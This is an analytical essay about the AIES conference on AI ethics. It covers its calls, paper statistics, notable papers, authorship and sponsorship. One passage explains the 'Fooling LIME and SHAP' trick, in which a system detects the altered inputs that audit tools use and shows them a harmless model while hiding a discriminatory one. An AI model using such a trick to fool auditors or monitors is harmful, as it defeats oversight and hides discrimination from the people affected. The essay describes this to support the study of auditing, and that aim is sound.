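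In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen make the related argument that existing AI can make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly, for instance by spreading false information that hampers the response to a pandemic, or by shifting power between states, companies and citizens. They describe these causal routes but do not measure them, so their paper gives a reason to study ordinary AI harms as possible contributors to catastrophe, but no evidence that the contribution is large.

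Work on human-level AI continued after 2023, although the calls had no item on it. The 2024 papers that AAAI published include *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. It examines the social and political assumptions in definitions of artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym of human-level AI.

### Did AIES keep safety and ethics together?

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, and they have often disagreed with safety researchers over which problems deserve attention and money. The calls support the view that AIES kept both groups in one venue. They have not put safety and ethics in separate tracks, as Roytburg and Miller complain that calls for papers tend to do. When the organisers divided the list of topics in 2026, they still put fairness, value alignment and scalable oversight under the same heading.

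Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers wrote papers together at twelve conferences, including AIES, from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and classified authors by the keywords in their papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

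The 83.1 percent figure seems to count only collaborations between specialists. It seems to leave out authors who had published on both safety and ethics, who make up 51 percent of the network and are the most likely to connect the two groups. The two group figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between them. That is 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1 percent, without any collaborations involving authors who had published on both subjects. The split is still real, since specialists who chose partners at random would stay within their own group only about half the time.

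They also found that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. This is weaker evidence of separation between the two groups than it looks, because the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0 percent.

The study can't settle the question for AIES. The conference supplied 535 of the papers, but Roytburg and Miller give no separate result for it. Their keywords also fit the conference's calls badly. "AI control" counts as safety and "meaningful human control" as ethics, so two papers on the same problem could be put in different categories.

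The opposite view is that AIES let long-term safety become marginal. There is some evidence for this. The calls dropped the item on human-level AI, and none of the 2025 poster titles mentions existential risk, superintelligence or human-level AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten venues, also treats AIES mainly as an ethics conference. It groups AIES with FAccT and says that machine learning and language conferences host most peer-reviewed technical safety work.

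AAAI now offers alignment researchers another venue. Its main conference had a special track on AI alignment in 2025, according to AAAI (2025), and dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists it again for 2026. Technical researchers could attend both conferences on one trip when AIES met alongside AAAI, but they have not been able to since 2021. Those who can afford only one trip will probably choose AAAI, the larger meeting.

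Long-term safety was never central among the papers, although "become marginal" implies that it once was. dblp lists no 2018 title that mentions human-level AI, even though the call had an item on it. Only a handful of papers dealt with such subjects, including Carey's and one by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on the risks of an AI race. The decline was mostly in how much the calls advertised the subject. Meanwhile, the conference has accepted technical work on present systems, such as the test of goal drift.

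Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who chairs UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, gave a keynote at the 2025 AIES meeting. In the abstract AIES published, she warns that AI ethics could disappear from debates on responsible AI, and calls the shift "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk" worrying. If she is right about the wider field, AIES helps counter that shift by still putting ethics first.

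Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways the two groups deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The papers by Prunkl and Whittlestone and by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are examples of critical bridging. Most of the record looks more like compartmentalised coexistence, with safety and ethics papers in the same proceedings but little sign in their titles of work on a common problem.

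## What the conference published and what it did for the field

From 2018 to 2025, AIES received 2,559 papers and accepted 843, almost half of them in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 program co-chairs gave the yearly figures in the *Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025). The two ratios in the table below are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Program committee | Submissions per member |
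|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 | 1.1 |

Nearly all the conference's growth came after 2023. Submissions stayed between 211 and 278 for five years, then tripled over the next two. The number of accepted papers rose by 177 between 2018 and 2025, with 170 of that increase after 2023.

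In 2025 the conference accepted 7 in every 22 papers, exactly the same rate as in 2019 and a higher rate than in 2023. The co-chairs nevertheless called that year's selection the "most competitive" to date, possibly because the reviewers turned down 510 papers, a record.

The figures are not fully consistent or complete. In the same guide, the program co-chairs say that the first meeting included 57 papers rather than 61, and the 2024 preface that Das and Green introduced also gives 57. Perhaps four papers were withdrawn after acceptance. With 57 papers, the acceptance rate for 2018 would be 35 percent. The totals for 2024 and 2025 leave out "a handful" of submissions that the organisers rejected without review.

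AAAI's proceedings pages for 2026 give no totals, but AAAI numbers the papers in order of the first author's surname, which allows a rough estimate. About 200 numbers separate a paper by Chowdhury Abdullah, near the start of the alphabet, from one by Parisa Suchdev. With the last few letters added, the total was probably close to the 238 of 2025, including some extended abstracts. So the number of accepted papers seems to have levelled off, though submissions may have kept rising.

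Growth changed how papers were presented and who reviewed them. The 2025 programme had eleven sessions of about four talks each, so roughly four out of five accepted papers were posters. The program co-chairs insist that neither form is more prestigious. They also had to find many reviewers quickly, and at least 471 of the 690 committee members in 2025 had not served the year before. Each member in 2025 had less to read than members did in 2018, but many must have been learning what an interdisciplinary conference expects.

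### Bias, audits, explanations and red-teaming

Some of the conference's best-known papers outside alignment are about finding or removing unfairness in AI systems. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), from the first meeting, proposed training two models against each other. The predictor estimates something useful, such as a person's income bracket. The adversary uses only the predictor's output to predict a protected characteristic, such as gender. If the adversary does better than chance, the output must contain information about gender.

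Training adjusts the predictor in small steps. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's error (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and h the gradient of the adversary's error. The predictor moves against

g − proj_h(g) − αh

The first term improves the predictor's predictions. The second removes any part of that step that would change the adversary's error, so that improving the predictions never also helps the adversary. The third makes the adversary's predictions worse, and α sets the strength of this term.

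Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training on invented data, where the right answer depended partly on which group a person belonged to. The predictor received the group, r, and a noisy score, u, that was higher on average for one group. Ordinary training gave both a positive weight, roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have fixed the problem, because u still carried information about the group. After adversarial training the weights were roughly 0.6u − 0.6r, so the predictor subtracted the advantage that one group had in u. This works mathematically, but it treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. A lender who did that with race might well be breaking discrimination law.

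On real census data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equality of odds. Among people who have high incomes, the model should predict a high income equally often for women and men, and the same should hold among people who don't. They got the two groups to within 1 percent of each other without losing much accuracy. Their result on word analogies was more mixed. The original model completed "he is to she as doctor is to" with "nurse", followed by "nanny". The retrained model still ranked "nurse" first, but followed it with "obstetrician" and "pediatrician".

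The paper also proves that the method satisfies the chosen definition of fairness if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but it acknowledges that neural networks mostly don't meet the proof's assumptions. Users have to choose a definition because equality of odds generally conflicts with giving every group the same rate of positive predictions.

Later researchers adopted the method as a standard option. *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021) describes it as a way to avoid the limits of cleaning the data before training. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) extends it to translation and notes that earlier studies had not applied it to large language models.

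Outsiders can test a company's model and publish the results, even though they cannot retrain it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 AIES paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini examined whether naming the companies had made a difference. They repeated the test and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

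The three named companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program still misclassified 31 percent of those women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent. Public embarrassment seems to work, but the study's design can't quite prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round and they might have been improving too. The error rates are now out of date, but auditing has become a regular subject at AIES. One of the six themes for paper sessions in 2026 was "Auditing and evaluating AI", according to Smith's *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (2026). The subject also has sceptics. The AAAI proceedings for 2026 include *No More Plaudits for Algorithm Audits*, by Alicia DeVrio and David Gray Widder.

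A best paper of 2026 audits language models for dialect bias that their answers might not reveal. Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah, who wrote it, describe the method in an interview, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026). They gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in four varieties of English: Standard American, African American, Nigerian Standard and Nigerian Pidgin. They then examined how likely each model was to call the speaker "reliable" or "irresponsible" as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They gave the models no information about race. Abdullah argues that ordinary testing would miss this kind of bias because it appears in the probabilities the model gives to words, not in the text it writes. He also argues that any difference must come from dialect, since the sentences mean the same thing. This does not quite follow, because a model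 might be reacting to informality, although including a standard Nigerian variety helps to separate the two.

Auditors also use software that explains a model's decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), presented at the 2020 meeting, described a way to deceive two popular tools of this kind. To explain why a model rejected an applicant, LIME and SHAP change the applicant's details many times, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple formula that shows which details mattered most.

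LIME and SHAP depend heavily on altered applicant records, which are often unrealistic. A dishonest company can exploit this weakness by training a second program to tell real applicants from altered ones. Its system then uses the biased model for real applicants and a harmless one for altered records, so LIME and SHAP mostly describe the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tested the trick on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They made the hidden models as discriminatory as possible. The one for defendants predicted high risk for every African American and low risk for everybody else. They report that neither tool flagged race or gender as important for any test case. But a regulator with the actual decisions could quickly see the discrimination by comparing outcomes by race. The result is therefore a strong argument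 against relying on explanations alone, but a weaker one against auditing in general.

Researchers were still working on defences five years later. *SHLIME* (2025), whose subtitle mentions foiling attacks on the two tools, reproduces the original charts for the Florida data for reference.

Developers of generative AI turned to red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent industry exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the best paper of that year's meeting. They examined what red-teaming covers, how developers organise it and how they decide whether a system has passed. They concluded that it can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also compiled a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

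This paper's effect is harder to judge. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and responds with eight lessons and several case studies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes most exercises for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in the model. Both fit Feffer and colleagues' argument, but many people had doubts about red-teaming by then, so the similarity doesn't show that the paper influenced either one.

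### Who writes the papers, and about whom

Two studies examined the conference itself. Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang (2021), in *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse Compared to Traditional Computer Science Conferences?*, looked at the authors, content and citations of papers at AIES and FAccT. They found that the two conferences covered topics that other venues did not, and that their range was widening. But their authorship was, for the most part, no more diverse than that of ordinary computer science conferences. White authors were more common, and Black researchers were about as rare.

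This is awkward for organisers who had begun to count "lived experience" of AI's effects as expertise. But they can only choose among people who submit and can afford to come. AIES 2026 charged regular participants $400 to $500 and students $250 to $305. It offered online viewing, but not to presenters.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed four years of papers from AIES and FAccT. They recorded whether each paper dealt with a concrete use of AI or with people's experience of it, how far it considered groups that AI harms, and whether it named those groups. They found that most papers had commendable aims but discussed marginalised groups only superficially. For example, a paper might propose a fairness measure for "protected groups" without mentioning a particular group or what had happened to it.

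Some of that is a reasonable division of labour. Zhang and colleagues' method works for any protected characteristic because it doesn't depend on a particular one. The finding is more troubling as a description of the whole literature, because someone has to find out who is affected and how before anyone can choose the right measure. Since most of the papers in the study predate the current calls, the study can't show whether the 2026 organisers' request for work on real deployments has made a difference.

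### Sponsors and their critics

AIES takes money from some of the companies whose products its authors study. Google was a gold sponsor in 2026 and IBM a silver one, according to AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026). Gold sponsorship costs $20,000 and silver $10,000, and the organisers write in AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* that they can keep fees low and give students scholarships "only with the help of our sponsors".

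At those prices the two companies paid $30,000 in total. There were around 200 papers or more, and nearly every one had an author in Malmö, so the money came to at most about $150 per person. The conference could probably run without it, but an extra $150 would be a lot for a student who pays $250.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) argued against such money in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, itself an AIES paper. They compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had funded research to look responsible, gain influence over universities, steer what scientists studied and find academics who would be useful to it. They also looked into the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities, and found that most of the professors whose funding they could trace had received some from a large technology company. They wanted universities to discuss whether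 to accept this money and, if so, on what conditions.

The sponsorship offer gives companies no say over papers. Gold and platinum sponsors get a promotional table, and all sponsors get some free registrations and a mention in the proceedings. Reviewers do not see the authors' names. AIES has also published work that is very critical of the industry, including the Abdallas' own paper, and this is decent evidence against direct interference by sponsors.

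The Abdallas worried mainly that researchers who depend on a company for grants or future jobs may avoid certain questions long before they submit anything, which reviewers can't correct by rejecting papers. Low fees don't address this problem, and dropping the sponsors wouldn't either, because most of the money that could influence a researcher goes to universities and laboratories. Company employees also help to run the conference. Kush Varshney of IBM Research was a conference co-chair in 2025, though nothing suggests that he favoured his employer.

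The student programme is the clearest use of outside money. In 2024 and 2025, the student chairs thanked the US National Science Foundation, SIGAI and AAAI for funding it. PhD students can apply even if they have no paper at the main conference. Under AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)* for 2026, those accepted get free registration and a travel stipend that depends partly on need. They give a short talk, present a poster and meet senior researchers who mentor them. AAAI has published student abstracts in the proceedings since 2024.

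### How much did AIES influence research?

The conference's growth is poor evidence that it influenced the field. FAccT first met in the same month as AIES, and interest in the ethics of AI rose nearly everywhere over the following years. Submissions doubled in the round after the 2023 meeting, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT was a cause. OpenAI released it in November 2022, less than four months before the deadline for the 2023 meeting, which left little time to write a paper about it for that year.

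The calls explain very little of the growth in submissions. Submissions rose by 60 percent in 2025, although the organisers reused the 2024 topic list word for word. They fell slightly in 2020, when the organisers rewrote the list. Submissions rose by about a third in 2021, when the organisers introduced a new scheme, but that year they also allowed longer papers and moved the meeting online.

AIES may also have contributed little to the influence of its best-known papers. Slack and colleagues put theirs online about three months before the 2020 meeting, and Feffer and colleagues did so about nine months before the 2024 meeting, so anyone could read and cite them without knowing that AIES existed. The reference list of *SHLIME* gives only the online version of Slack and colleagues' paper. Raji and Buolamwini's study followed up an audit that had appeared at the first FAccT, so that line of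 research began there. Most of the papers described above would also have suited FAccT.

Acuna and Liang found that AI ethics conferences had a growing impact on other computer science conferences. This is the closest to direct evidence of AIES's effect on the field, but they studied AIES together with FAccT, and citations mostly measure how useful a paper is, wherever it was published.

AIES has provided a yearly peer-reviewed meeting where lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists could all publish, with a non-archival option for those who needed a journal article. It has also honoured work outside computer science. In 2026 it gave a best paper award specifically for law and policy to Benjamin Lange, for a paper on alignment and fiduciary duties (MCML, *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin Lange*, 2026). It has also paid for PhD students to attend. These are useful services, though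 FAccT offers some of them too. It is conjecture that AIES or its calls led people to do research they would not otherwise have done.

The organisers could test part of the conference's effect on the field. Their reviewers' recommendations show which papers were narrowly accepted and which were narrowly rejected, and the two groups should be of similar quality. If the accepted papers later attracted many more citations, the conference itself probably made the difference. The organisers could also test the effect of the calls directly by counting submissions on each topic before and after the calls listed it.
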